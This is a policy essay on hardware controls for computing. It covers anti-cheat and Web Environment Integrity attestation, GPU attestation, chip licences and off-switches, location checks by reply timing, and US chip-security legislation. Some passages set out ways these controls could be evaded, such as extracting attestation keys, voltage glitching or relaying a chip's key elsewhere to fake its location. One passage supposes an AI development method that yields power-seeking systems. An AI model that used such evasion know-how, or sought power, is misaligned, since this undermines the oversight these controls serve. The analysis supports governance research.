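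Linux users can build their own kernels, which is one of the system's main attractions, but this also lets a cheater build a kernel that feeds false information to anti-cheat software. Two widely used anti-cheat products, Easy Anti-Cheat and BattlEye, have worked since 2021 with Proton, software from the games company Valve that runs Windows games on Linux. But each publisher has to turn that support on, and many have chosen not to.

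Electronic Arts allowed Linux players into *Apex Legends* and then blocked them all in October 2024. It said that cheats on Linux were harder to detect and took too much of its attention for such a small platform. It also said it couldn't reliably distinguish a genuine Steam Deck, Valve's handheld Linux computer, from cheat software posing as one. The ban also excluded honest players, including people who had never altered their Steam Decks.

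This case supports the defenders of trusted computing more than the Play Integrity case does. The publisher refused honest players partly because their machines could not prove what they were running. If a Steam Deck could attest that it was running Valve's unmodified system, the publisher could readmit its owner and still refuse cheaters. Players who build their own kernels would remain shut out, as Anderson predicted for people who modify open-source software. The case also supports his point about incumbents, because each large game that runs only on Windows makes it harder to leave Windows, even when Microsoft had no part in the publisher's decision.

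### Web Environment Integrity

*Web Environment Integrity Explainer* (Wiser, Benko and colleagues, 2023), written by four Google engineers, proposed extending attestation from apps to websites. A web page would ask an attester, usually part of the operating system, for a short verdict on the device. The attester would sign the verdict together with a hash of the page's request, so that nobody could reuse it for a different request. The page would send the signed verdict to the website's server, which would decide whether to trust the attester and how to respond.

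The engineers wanted to help websites detect bots, fake accounts and advertising fraud. Websites already did this by collecting enough detail about each browser to recognise it again, which also let them track people. A short verdict would reveal less than those details. On 8 May, *Intent to Prototype* (Wiser, 2023) announced plans to build the feature for Chrome, starting with Android.

In the proposal, the engineers acknowledged that websites might exclude browsers or operating systems that could not attest, and they suggested a "holdback" to prevent this. For a small share of device and website pairs, the system would behave as if it did not support attestation. At 5%, a website that blocked every unattested visitor would lose one in twenty of its ordinary customers, giving it a strong reason not to block unattested visitors.

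But a holdback would also let bots hide. Wiser said anti-fraud companies had warned that it would make the feature less useful. Rick Byers, another Chrome engineer, replied that bots could hide in the same way among people whose browsers were too old or too new to support attestation. He also doubted that attestation could give certainty, because someone could connect a bot to the keyboard, mouse and screen of a genuine device. Wiser thought the project might well rely on holdbacks eventually, but never committed to them.

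Outside Google the reaction was much more hostile. Chris Palmer, who had recently left the Chrome team, urged Google to retract the proposal. He argued that such controls keep blocking legitimate uses, especially accessibility tools, even after cheats have found a way around them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warned in *WEI?* that websites would probably block people without an approved system and that new browsers would find it harder to enter the market. The IAB accepted attestation for services that intentionally restrict access but opposed it for services meant to be open to everyone, partly because it would hamper security research. It asked that any attestation signal have a clear fallback for people whose devices cannot attest.

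Google withdrew the proposal on 2 November 2023. Its *Increasing trust for embedded media* (2023) announced a narrower experiment for video and audio players inside Android apps, with no plans to extend it.

The episode counts against any reading of Anderson in which incumbents simply get their way. Google has the most widely used browser, yet it abandoned the proposal within six months of announcing the prototype. The episode also complicates the defenders' argument that attestation is optional. The proposal explicitly aimed to let people browse without attestation, but only the holdback would have stopped websites from requiring it, and the engineers could not agree that its drawbacks were acceptable.

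A related check returned in 2026 in Google's new reCAPTCHA, a test that websites use to tell people from bots, which sometimes asks visitors to scan a code with their phone. Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* (2026) reported that an Android phone needs a recent version of Google Play Services to pass, so phones without Google's software fail by default. Doctorow (2026), in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, called it as bad as the 2023 plan. It could be harder to resist in one respect, because websites can adopt it without changes to the browser. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is working on anonymous tokens as an alternative. Mozilla argues in *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) that a website can control bots by limiting how often each visitor acts, without knowing what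 software they run.

### What an Nvidia GPU can prove

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have supported attestation since the Hopper generation, as part of confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's data and code from the company that operates the server. Each GPU holds its own private key, for which Nvidia has issued a certificate. The customer's software sends a nonce, and the GPU returns signed measurements of its firmware and settings. A verifier compares these measurements with the reference values Nvidia publishes for each firmware and driver version.

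A successful check proves that a genuine Nvidia GPU signed the statement, that it started with firmware Nvidia recognises and that the protected mode is on. It does not prove what the GPU is computing, because a chip could produce the same valid statement while training a frontier model, running a chatbot or forecasting the weather. The check also does not reveal who owns the chip or where it is, though some location checks would use attestation to establish which chip is replying. To learn which program is running, the verifier also needs a statement from the server's main processor, which can measure the virtual machine that controls the GPU.

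Nvidia makes the chip, certifies its key and publishes the approved reference values. This is the concentration of control that worried Anderson, but it does little harm while the customer is the one asking for proof. That changes if a regulator asks instead. An owner using an open-source driver, such as the Nova driver that Nvidia is helping to develop, would have measurements that matched none of the reference values unless Nvidia or the regulator added them.

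Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have relied on developers to report their own computing use, and that none has an independent technical way to check the figures. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that hardware could produce verifiable reports of how much computation a developer used, on what data and with which training methods. It might also let an outside auditor test a model without access to its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

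Suppose a developer says that it trained a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the 10^25 at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Attested chips could run an approved program that counts the operations and signs the total. If the program and the hardware were sound, the regulator would know that those chips had done 8 × 10^24 operations. But it would not know whether the developer had done another 4 × 10^24 on undeclared chips, which would take the total over the threshold. To find those chips, the regulator would need a chip registry, inspections or some other evidence.

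The approved list would also be harder to write than a bank's. Researchers change their training programs constantly, and each change produces a new measurement. If the list named whole training programs, it would exclude new methods until somebody approved them. Approving only a small counting program that runs underneath, and letting the developer use any training code on top, would be less restrictive. However, that program would have to recognise and count the relevant operations correctly whatever the code did, and nobody has shown that this works against a developer trying to cheat.

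Companies sell products that do basic remote attestation, but using it to verify claims about training is still a research problem. O'Gara and colleagues list tampering, chip owners' privacy and the variety of data-centre networks among the unsolved problems.

The threat also changes, because a confidential computing customer wants the protection to work, while a chip's owner under a governance scheme may want to defeat it. That owner has physical possession of the chip and may have a government's resources. Rohlf (2024), a security researcher, compares such schemes to DRM because their design and enforcement are very similar. He thinks Nvidia's confidential computing could in theory serve as a base for governance, but warns that such protected environments have often had software flaws and that a state will usually be able to carry out physical attacks. In October 2025, academic researchers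 used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract secret keys, including attestation keys, from current server processors. They showed that someone with such a key could run work on an Nvidia GPU without its protections and still pass attestation.

Rohlf thinks the important question is how the cost of an attack grows with the number of chips. If a single software flaw works on every chip, attacking 100,000 chips costs the same as attacking one. If the attacker has to take each chip apart to extract its own key, at say $1,000 per chip, attacking 100,000 costs $100 million. Ansari accepts that perfect protection is unrealistic and recommends hardware that reveals tampering afterwards, like the seals nuclear inspectors use.

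When a key leaks, the usual remedy is to revoke it. That works well if the key belongs to one chip, but if it certified a whole batch, the verifier must either revoke it and cut off every honest owner in the batch or keep accepting forgeries. GrapheneOS describes a partial solution called pinning, in which the verifier records a device's key at the first check and expects the same key at later ones. An attacker then can't use a key leaked from another device. Pinning depends on the first check being genuine, so a regulator would want to do that check before the chip reached its owner.

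## Operating licences and off-switches

A regulator can learn through attestation that a chip is suspect, but the chip keeps working unless somebody acts on the result. With an operating licence, the chip itself enforces the limit by stopping when the licence expires.

Designers can't count on an order to stop reaching a chip, since a smuggler could keep stolen chips in a shielded building with no internet connection. The usual design is therefore a dead man's switch, which turns the chip off if the authority stops sending signals, just as a train stops if its driver releases a pedal.

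### From random number to full stop

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, sets out the cycle. When the power comes on, the chip's usage allowance is zero. The chip generates a nonce, here a random number of 128 bits, and the owner's software passes it to the licensing authority. The authority decides whether this owner may use the chip. If so, it signs a licence that fits only that nonce and sends it back. The chip checks the signature with a public key it already holds, adds the licensed amount to its allowance and starts work. Each operation then takes one unit off:

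*allowance left = amount licensed − operations done*

At zero the chip stops. It starts again only after it has sent out another nonce and received another licence.

The nonce prevents replays, as it does in attestation, but here the chip issues the challenge and the authority answers it. Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches any of 36 trillion earlier licences at about 1 in 10^25.

To switch off a cluster, the authority stops signing new licences for it. The chips then run until their allowances run out. If owners renew 30-day licences on evenly spread dates, half of all chips will still be working 15 days after the authority stops signing. Shorter licences make the shutdown faster but leave honest owners less time to cope with a fault at the authority.

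### Three places to put the switch

#### In the firmware

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, proposed adding the licence check through a firmware update. This is the quickest option, and it would reach even chips that customers already own. The main version doesn't use a nonce. Each licence names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The paper's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The chip stores the highest serial number it has used and rejects any licence that doesn't exceed it. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer's signature protects it from tampering by the owner.

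The chip must store those serial numbers in memory that the owner cannot rewrite. One-time fuses would work, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used up one fuse, five years of 30-day licences would take about 61. In practice the number would be higher, because the chip loses the rest of a partly used licence whenever it powers down. A chip with few spare fuses would therefore need long licences. For chips with no suitable memory, Petrie proposes using the nonce instead.

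Petrie guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six. Nvidia's H100 appears to have the necessary security features already, though the amount of free protected memory is not publicly documented. The cost is mostly engineering time. The main weakness is that the whole scheme depends on a few checks in one place. An attacker who disturbs the chip's voltage at the right moment can sometimes make it accept altered firmware. A flawed firmware release is also hard to withdraw, because chips can keep running it until their owners install a later version.

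#### Across the whole chip

Petrie's 2025 design removes the single point of attack by scattering thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block performs a simple but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing a data packet, only while it has its own licence. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

The blocks take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows 40,000 for a whole block. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so:

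*10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 0.4 billion transistors*

*0.4 billion ÷ 80 billion = 0.005, or 0.5%*

This figure treats the blocks' share of transistors as their share of chip area, and it leaves out the circuits that carry nonces and licences to and from them. Even if the figure were doubled, chip area would be a smaller obstacle than the need to build the blocks into a new generation of chips, because they cannot be added to existing hardware.

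The blocks hold no secret for an attacker to extract, because each contains only the authority's public key, fixed permanently in the circuit. Petrie also proposes mixing several kinds of block, so that a quantum computer able to forge one type of signature would not unlock the chip. Adding blocks does not help against someone who tampers with the design before manufacture, so Petrie proposes taking apart a sample of finished chips and comparing them with the plans.

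The redundancy that makes the chip harder to attack could also make it less reliable for its owner, because every block has to work. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, a chip with 10,000 of them would have about a 1% chance of at least one failure. Spare circuits might compensate for some of these failures.

#### Around the chip

The third design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), leaves the AI chip mostly unchanged and adds a second processor, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) call the guarantee processor in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. It sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can inspect the data and instructions passing in either direction. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both the chip and the guarantee processor.

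Such a processor could enforce other rules besides a simple operating licence. It could, for instance, require a licence only for computations above a certain size. A threshold set for frontier training would not affect the weather laboratory in the earlier example, whereas the other two designs would stop all its jobs once the licence lapsed. But whoever controls the rules can also tighten them after the sale. The processor might require a firmware update every three months or so and block the chip if the owner missed one.

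Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how the enclosure could work. A fine conductor winds through its walls, and cutting or drilling changes the conductor's electrical properties. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation, unusual voltages and sudden temperature changes, and a battery keeps them running when the machine is unplugged. When a sensor detects tampering, the device can erase its secret keys, so that it can no longer sign valid statements about itself. It can also destroy the AI chip, for example with a surge from a capacitor, thousands of microscopic fuses in the silicon, or nanothermite, which burns hot enough to ruin the circuits. Petrie and colleagues would keep the trigger for destroying the chip separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set it off remotely.

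Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that buyers would tolerate an extra cost of 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level support. They do not estimate the cost of the whole system, but encryption would account for some of it. Encrypting everything an H100 sends over its fastest links to other chips would need about 3% as much computing power as the chip has.

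By one estimate, manufacturers would take one to four years to build the hardware into all leading chips, and those chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace older ones in frontier work. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the process would end between mid-2030 and late 2034. Parts added to existing chips could be ready sooner but would be easier to remove.

The enclosure is the weak point. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four devices on sale held the top rating under the US standard for secure hardware. They think state attackers can probably break even the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate. An enclosure for AI chips would also have to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip.

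| Design | Maturity | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licence | Paper design; estimated six months to a robust version | Engineering time, no new hardware | One successful attack on the firmware check defeats it |
| Embedded blocks | Paper design; needs a new chip generation | About 0.5% of the chip's area | Permanently tied to the authority's key |
| FlexHEG | Partial prototype that measures power use; 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips | Target of 1% to 2% in ordinary use | States can probably break the enclosure, and repairs are difficult |

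### What an off-switch could achieve

Theft is the easiest case for operating licences. The owner reports the loss, and the authority stops issuing licences for the stolen chips, which become useless once their current allowance runs out. This harms no lawful user, and thieves who know the chips will stop being useful have less reason to steal them.

Diversion, in which a buyer secretly sends chips on to a forbidden destination, is a much larger problem. In March 2026, US prosecutors announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a cofounder of the server maker Supermicro. They allege that he masterminded a $2.5 billion scheme to send the company's servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, Fortune (2026) reported, and prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. Export controls allow prosecutors to punish such a scheme afterwards, but they don't stop servers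 that have already arrived from working. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) therefore recommends chips that shut down or slow down in unauthorised places. The paper predicts that this would reduce the number of working smuggled chips, but does not present it as a replacement for export controls.

A licence alone would not have stopped a scheme of that kind, because the sham company could have applied for licences and passed them on with the servers. Petrie acknowledges in the 2024 paper that smugglers could file false applications, and relies on random inspections to find out which chips are missing. Licences would still help, because a smuggler who now has to deceive officials once, at the time of sale, would have to deceive them again at every renewal. An authority that also knew where each chip was would be much harder to fool.

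Off-switches could also help in an emergency. Petrie imagines a frontier laboratory discovering that a common way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems capable of making biological weapons. The authority could withhold licences while governments decided what to do, even from chips in places that inspectors could not enter. This would also stop harmless work, because neither the firmware licence nor the embedded blocks can distinguish dangerous training runs from uses such as weather forecasting. It would also be slow unless licences were very short. With 30-day licences, some chips would keep training for most of a month.

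Petrie suggests that governments could let manufacturers sell licensed chips to customers whom export controls now exclude. A harmless user in a restricted country would probably prefer a chip that someone else can disable to no chip at all. But these users would benefit only if governments relaxed the controls, and governments could easily keep the controls and require licences as well.

### How a lawful owner could lose service

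No authority has yet licensed AI chips in this way, so there is no record of outages. But the designs show where the service could fail.

Suppose the weather laboratory's 64 chips run on 30-day licences and the authority goes offline for 40 days. Under a fail-closed rule, the laboratory loses 40 days minus whatever time its licence had left when the outage began. It would lose 10 days if it had just renewed and 39 if its licence had one day left. If it were halfway through its licence, it would lose 25 days, or 38,400 hours of chip time. A power cut could make the stoppage much longer, because the allowance in an embedded block returns to zero whenever the power goes off. If the power failed two days into the outage, even a cluster with a new licence would stand idle for the remaining 38 days.

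Under a fail-open rule, the laboratory would lose nothing, but a thief could keep a stolen chip running indefinitely by unplugging the network cable. Both of Petrie's designs fail closed, and so does a FlexHEG device that has to install regular updates.

Spare licences could have carried the weather laboratory through the outage, and the firmware design lets a chip store several. However, an owner could also save them up to outlast a deliberate shutdown. Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof that an owner has used its old licences before issuing it more, which would remove the laboratory's reserve. For embedded blocks, Petrie proposes licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriered storage devices as a backup. If the backup also failed, the laboratory would be shut down for nearly all of a 40-day outage.

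Missed renewals would probably affect small owners most. Petrie expects large companies, which own most AI chips, to automate renewals. Someone who keeps chips disconnected from the internet for security would have to collect the chips' identity numbers and send them to the regulator, perhaps by email. They would also need a new licence after every restart in the designs that use a nonce.

The authority might also close permanently. If a company ran it and became insolvent, a successor would need the old private key, because embedded blocks will never accept a different one. With firmware, the chip's manufacturer could instead send out an update containing a new regulator's key, provided the manufacturer was still in business.

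Hackers who copied the private key could issue unlimited licences, which would hurt the regulator more than the chips' owners. If they destroyed every copy of the key, Petrie warns, the chips would be disabled permanently. Encrypted backups in several places would protect against this, but each backup is another copy that could be stolen. Giving each batch of chips its own key would limit the damage from a theft.

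A government could order the authority to cut off a company or a whole country, and the authority could do so just by not answering licence requests. Outsiders might mistake this for administrative delay. If the licences exist to prevent smuggling and a government withholds them to win a trade dispute, the owners it cuts off are wrongly excluded. Requiring several parties to sign each licence would make a stolen key less useful, but might also let any of them block a renewal.

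Finally, a chip could register ordinary handling as an attack. This could happen when someone opens an enclosure to replace a failed part, or when a delivery moves from a freezing lorry into a warm building and sets off a sensor for rapid temperature changes. Petrie and Aarne want false alarms to be rare and would prefer that nobody ever opened a sealed enclosure. Avoiding that is harder when an enclosure holds several chips, because one of them is more likely to need repair. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest including spare chips so that the others can keep working when one fails.

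The harm from a false alert depends on how the device responds. The earlier example of a 100,000-chip cluster had ten false alerts a day. If every alert destroyed a chip, the owner would lose 3,650 chips a year, or 3.65% of the cluster. Erasing the chip's keys instead would be less wasteful if the manufacturer could inspect the chip and install new keys. The firmware design also has a mild version of this problem. To catch tampering, it could compare several usage meters and discard the remaining allowance if they disagreed, but an owner with a faulty meter would then lose time that the regulator had already granted.

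### The H20 and the plan for a licensing law

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US export controls. The US government had blocked H20 sales in April and allowed them again about two weeks before the summons. The regulator claimed that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking its chips and shutting them down remotely. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator attributed this claim to unnamed American AI experts. The regulator also pointed to calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips.

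That is thin evidence for a switch in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor for remote access or control. But the H20's buyers could not easily check, since they cannot inspect or replace all of the firmware that Nvidia signs. By 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Beijing may also have wanted the companies to buy Chinese chips, so it is hard to know how much the suspicion of a switch mattered. Petrie and colleagues want FlexHEG to be open source and open to audit, partly so that rival states can check that it has no hidden controls.

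Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August, makes a general case against such controls. It argues that a built-in off-switch would help hackers and create a single point of failure. It lists uses of Nvidia's processors, including medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. It also cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, a US National Security Agency encryption chip that gave the government a way to read users' messages and in which researchers found serious flaws.

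The argument about a single point of failure is good. Thousands of security blocks would make a chip difficult to unlock, but they would all still depend on the same authority and its keys. The Clipper comparison fits less well, because a licensing authority needs a key to sign permissions, and that key would not let it read anyone's data. Nvidia also objects to switches that work without the user's knowledge or consent, but owners would know about a legally required licence, even if they had never agreed to it. Nvidia's list of uses runs from supercomputers to game consoles, while the proposals concern AI accelerators, so a hospital would be at risk only if its equipment relied on a licensed chip.

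Nvidia's denial is also compatible with Petrie's claim that the H100 could support a firmware licence. A chip can have the parts needed for an off-switch without having one, and Nvidia would have to write and sign an update to add it.

In May 2025, US Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, told Reuters that he planned a bill to stop chips from starting up without a proper licence under export controls. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsored that month, did not go that far, and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft barred features that could disable a chip without due process. In November 2026, Foster said that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), the bill would require licences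 to operate advanced GPUs, and a chip could not connect until its licence was verified.

That description leaves open what the chip would connect to and who would issue the licence. A single check at connection would also be quite different from an allowance that runs down. As long as it stayed connected, a chip that had passed the check could work through a 40-day outage, even if someone had stolen it the day after the check.

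## Location checks

Location verification is meant to check which region a chip is in, which an operating licence does not show. It usually does this by timing the chip's replies to servers at known places.

A fast reply to a location check proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may come from a smuggled chip or from an honest owner's chip on a poor network. How much a failed check harms an honest owner therefore depends heavily on whether it only triggers a report or also stops the chip.

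### What a reply time proves

GPS would be much more precise, but its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. Faking them is also easy and can cost as little as $200, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The study compared three families of methods and found that the least precise was the hardest to cheat.

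| Method | Source of the position | Typical precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | The device's own reading of satellite signals | 3 to 100 m | Poor reception indoors, easy to fake |
| Nearby transmitters | Phone masts and Wi-Fi routers in range | 50 to 500 m in cities | Insecure signals, usually needs an added antenna |
| Reply time | Servers that time the chip's answers | 10 to 1,000 km | Needs many secure servers in the right places |

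To time a reply, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a nonce, which the chip signs and returns as in remote attestation. The landmark measures the round-trip time, *RTT*. The chip spends part of that time, *t*, processing the message, and the rest covers the journey there and back. The journey one way therefore took half of *RTT* − *t*. If signals travel no faster than *v*, then:

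*distance ≤ v × (RTT − t) ÷ 2*

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in glass fibre. If processing time is negligible, each millisecond of round-trip time allows for 100 km of distance, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 km from the landmark, a server at a known location. With several landmarks, each reply time sets the radius of a circle around one landmark, and the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

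The result is a maximum distance, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes, because cables take detours and busy routers delay messages. A chip 300 km away could easily take 10 milliseconds to reply. A cheat can add delay but cannot remove the signal's travel time. Shenzhen, China, is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip there needs at least 25 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Kuala Lumpur over fibre. If the landmark gets its answer in 5 milliseconds, whatever answered is within 500 km.

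That guarantee depends on the signal speed the verifier assumes. Radio signals travel through air at almost 300,000 km a second, so someone with a private microwave link could be 50% farther away than the fibre calculation allows. A verifier who wanted certainty would have to allow 150 km for each millisecond of round-trip time.

A verifier that assumes a lower speed, because ordinary internet traffic is slower than light in fibre, may underestimate how far away a chip could be. IAPS warns that an adversary could use dark fibre, meaning cable that nobody else is using, to avoid the usual congestion and detours. Suppose a verifier assumes 100,000 km a second and a chip answers in 10 milliseconds. The verifier would place the chip within 500 km, but on a nearly straight dark fibre it could be almost 1,000 km away.

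Processing time creates a similar problem. If the verifier subtracts 5 milliseconds for processing but the chip needs only one, the calculated maximum distance is 400 km too short. Subtracting nothing is safer for the regulator, but it adds 100 km to the radius of an honest owner's circle for every millisecond the chip spends signing.

The formula also doesn't show which device replied, so the check's reliability depends on how well the chip's private key is protected. A smuggler who extracted the key could leave it on a computer in Kuala Lumpur and send the chip to China, and the replies would arrive as quickly as before.

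### Honest owners who cannot pass

At 100 km per millisecond, a round trip of 200 milliseconds allows for a distance of 20,000 km, which is about as far apart as two places on Earth can be, so a reply that slow can't rule out any location. Replies from an owner who connects through a geostationary satellite, 36,000 km up, can never rule out a location either, because the signal has to travel between the ground and the satellite four times, which takes more than 470 milliseconds.

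A fast connection may not help if the nearest landmark is far away. Suppose the weather laboratory from the earlier examples keeps its 64 chips in Hanoi and the nearest landmark is in Singapore, about 2,200 km away. Even a perfectly straight cable would give a round trip of 22 milliseconds, which would show only that the chips were within 2,200 km of Singapore. That area includes the Chinese island of Hainan, so even with the best connection in Vietnam, the laboratory could not use that landmark to show that its chips were outside China.

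A landmark in Hanoi could solve the problem, but with little margin. The Chinese border is about 140 km from the city, so the reply would have to arrive within 1.4 milliseconds, including any processing time the verifier had not subtracted. Owners in Lisbon or São Paulo could pass with a far worse connection because they have no restricted country nearby.

Landmarks will probably be scarcest where owners already have the worst networks. IAPS expects most landmarks to be servers that cloud providers and telecommunications firms keep in data centres, and those companies build where they have many customers. IAPS accepts that choosing the sites is difficult and that the operator would have to revise the map as traffic patterns changed.

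An owner who passes at first may still fail later. IAPS suggests recording each chip's usual reply time and investigating if it changes, since the chip may have moved. But the reply time also changes when a data centre switches internet providers or a ship damages an undersea cable. If rerouting raised the round trip from 8 to 60 milliseconds, the calculated maximum distance would grow from 800 to 6,000 km even though the chip had not moved.

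Sites that stay disconnected from the internet for security cannot answer remote location checks. Inspectors could visit them instead. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another option, in which systems in the same installation keep confirming that their neighbours are still present. This reveals less about the owner and would detect the theft of a few servers. But it shows only that the machines are together, so it would not detect a smuggler moving the whole installation.

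### The estimates from IAPS and CSET

According to IAPS, confirming that a chip was outside certain countries was easier than finding a chip that could be anywhere in the world, which still had several unsolved problems. IAPS thought the easier check was probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible. It estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, or less than $10 per chip if spread over 100,000 chips.

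*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, was more reserved. It judged methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and favoured timed replies to a central system, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It considered this more robust than inventory software, video inspections or asking owners to post their chips to an inspector. Timed replies should also cost less than physical inspections in the long run, as the number of chips grows.

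CSET called the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Its assessment may differ from that of IAPS partly because inspectors have to travel and be paid, whereas the IAPS figure was for software. CSET also thought the method's shortcomings had received too little attention in earlier discussion. It expected location checks to generate leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs. This modest claim fits the mathematics, because a slow reply gives officials a reason to look at a site but does not show that smuggling occurred.

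CSET recommends that regulators let companies choose their own methods at first. After a trial period, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, could require the method that worked best or continue to let companies choose. A trial would also show how often honest sites fail, which can't be calculated from the formula alone.

CSET also wants a single body to keep a record of where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner, and to report any that are elsewhere. This would help second-hand buyers, because if each seller kept its own records, a lawfully resold chip could appear to be missing. It would have a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks and reporting servers, so that no company with a stake in the results controlled them.

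### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, with which customers can verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use it. Neoclouds are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool combines data from the servers with communication delays. Nvidia will also keep sending people to check customers' sites after delivery.

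Fleet Intelligence dates from 2025 and covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs at the time of the announcement. That is a serious test of the software, though only about as many chips as O'Gara and colleagues counted in one typical frontier training cluster. The customers who adopted the tool before Nvidia required it had little reason to cheat, so its success with them is weak evidence of how it would perform against a smuggler.

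Nvidia presents the tool as a way to give auditors evidence, and its announcement does not describe shutting down chips that fail. The company can therefore adopt it without contradicting its 2025 statement against kill switches. But a neocloud that cannot satisfy Nvidia may find it hard to buy more chips, so one with a poor network could still lose business. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool is free and expects the wider compliance programme to matter most to Nvidia's partners in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. The arrangement differs from CSET's advice because Nvidia supplies the tool that checks its own sales.

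### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act*, which would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that AI chips be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before export. Exporters would have to report credible information that a chip had moved, changed hands or been tampered with.

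The first version ordered Commerce to study ways to modify how illicitly acquired chips function, and to require any additional mechanism it then found appropriate. It did not bar kill switches, so the protection against disabling features that CSIS noted in a draft must have come from a later text.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). The new version specified the result required more than the method. Within a year, according to the text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Commerce would have to require each exported product to be "secured by a chip security mechanism that enables reliable verification" of whether someone had illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern". The requirement applied "to the maximum extent practicable".

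Huizenga offered another version in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) kept the one-year deadline and the central duty, but replaced "to the maximum extent practicable" with a weaker condition. The duty would apply only so far as it was consistent with recommendations that Commerce would send to Congress within 210 days. Commerce could therefore limit what it had to require by recommending little.

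The June text also lists ways to comply:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another body that Commerce considers reliable, if it keeps secure control of the chips
- timed replies to a trusted landmark, using software or firmware
- other methods that Commerce finds convincing

The requirements cover only data-centre products outside the United States. Commerce could require the owner's side to report a chip whenever a check fails to confirm that nobody has diverted it, but the rule would have to allow reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. The Hanoi laboratory could use that time to ask for an inspection. Commerce could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and certain other conditions held.

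#### The bar on kill switches

Under the June text, the section cannot be read as directing Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing makes a device behave differently depending on where it is. A second clause applies the same limit to location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

The clause on kill switches prevents anyone from reading the Act as an instruction to require them, but it does not forbid a manufacturer to build one. Another clause leaves Commerce's other export-control powers intact, so the Act would not stop the department from trying to require a kill switch under those. Supporters sometimes overstate this protection. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, argues that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

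#### The defence bill of December 2026

On 8 December 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiators had agreed for the annual defence bill. The bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that the bill takes language from the Chip Security Act.

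Neither fact shows whether the bill kept the ban on requiring kill switches and geofencing, since a bill can reuse another bill's language without including every clause. The bill was also not law when these reports appeared. The House could vote on it that week, but it would still need to pass the Senate and go to the President.

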